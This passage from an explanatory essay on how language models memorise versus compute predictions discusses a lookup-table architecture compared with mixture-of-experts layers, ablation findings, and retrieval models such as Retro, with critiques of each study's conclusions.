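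This table supplies information about the phrase the model has just read, rather than listing next tokens as Scott's table does. The rest of the network determines how that information affects the prediction.

### Table or experts

Cheng and colleagues compared the table with extra MLP capacity in a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and runs only a few for each token, so most of its parameters are idle at any moment, as are most rows of a table. The researchers kept total parameters and computation per token fixed, and varied how they divided the idle parameters between the experts and the table.

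At the larger of two training budgets, the loss was 1.7248 with experts alone and 1.7109 with about 20% of the idle parameters in the table. With about 60% in the table, the model was roughly as good as one with experts alone, and beyond that it got worse. The best split was similar at both budgets. Lookup can therefore replace some computation without raising the loss, but only up to a point.

They then trained two models with 26.7 billion parameters on the same 262 billion tokens. One replaced 17 of its 72 selectable experts per layer with a table of 5.7 billion parameters:

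| Test | Experts only (%) | Experts and table (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (facts) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| PopQA (facts) | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 70.1 | 73.8 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 28.3 | 30.7 |

TriviaQA and PopQA gained the least in this selection, though they should have gained the most if the table were mainly a store of facts. One reason could be that the experts the table replaced had also stored facts. Cheng and colleagues attribute the gains in reasoning to the table freeing early layers for other work. On the last tokens of names, the vectors after layer 5 of the model with the table were most similar to those after about layer 12 of the model without it. That fits their explanation, although similar vectors don't prove that the layers do the same work.

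Switching off the table in the trained model cut scores on factual tests to 29–44% of their original level, while reading comprehension scores stayed at 81–93%. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the table is the main store of the model's factual knowledge.

This claim is too strong. If the tested model was the one above, keeping 29% of its TriviaQA score would leave it at about 15%, while the model trained without a table scores 48.8%. Much of the drop could occur because the later layers were trained with the table's output and then run without it, a mismatch the researchers acknowledge. The facts may also be stored outside the table. If the table helps the model recognise "Princess of Wales" and the experts store facts about her, removing the table would make those facts unreachable without deleting them. Reading comprehension would suffer less, because the passage supplies the facts.

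### Copying from an external database

Other models look up text outside the network. Borgeaud and others introduced one called Retro in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (2021). Retro divides its input into chunks, finds similar chunks in a database, and attends to them and to the text that followed them. With a large enough database, it performed about as well as GPT-3 on the Pile while using 4% of the parameters. Borgeaud and others concluded that Retro combines retrieved text with what it has learned, rather than only copying.

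Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*, tested this on their own 425-million-parameter version. Retrieval lowered the loss by 11% overall, by 42% on GitHub code and by 3% on Wikipedia. They then grouped tokens by overlap, which is the length of the longest run of tokens that ends in the given token and also appears in the retrieved text. If the text reads "the old red barn" and a retrieved chunk contains "a red barn", "barn" has an overlap of two.

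Almost all the improvement came from tokens with some overlap. At an overlap of five, the average loss was 6% of the loss for tokens with no overlap. For tokens that did not appear in the retrieved text, retrieval made predictions slightly worse on average. Norlund and colleagues conclude that the gains come almost entirely from copying.

This conclusion is probably right for most of the gain, but the method favours it because tokens are grouped using the token that actually came next. If the retrieved chunk says "red house" and the text continues "red barn", a model that copies will wrongly predict "house". Since "barn" is not in the chunk, the resulting loss is counted in the group without overlap, where it could hide some of the benefit of related text. The model was also small, and the version without retrieval was the same network with its retrieval layers removed, not one trained separately.

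Retro copies tokens from database text in a way that resembles an induction rule. Researchers using an n-gram table built without that text would classify many of the copied tokens as computed.

### From tasks to single tokens

These interventions are better evidence about mechanisms than agreement with a table, but they test sets of weights on types of task. A drop in accuracy on factual questions after an edit doesn't show which tokens in an answer the model recalled.

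Engram's gate gives each token a number, which tends to be high at the end of names and fixed phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way". However, the 27B model has eight gates per token, and Cheng and colleagues show the ones that best match such phrases. A high value also means that the model recognised the phrase it had just read, not that it looked up the next token.

The curvature edit could provide a more direct test. Researchers could give the original and edited versions of OLMo 2 the same preceding tokens at every position and record where the top token changes. In the sheep problem, it would change at the final sum and almost nowhere before. They could then sort the tokens with Scott's table and compare the classes at equal margins. If the edit changed memorised names like "Ephraim" but left inferences like "jetty" intact, it would separate two kinds of prediction that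 the table groups together as computed.
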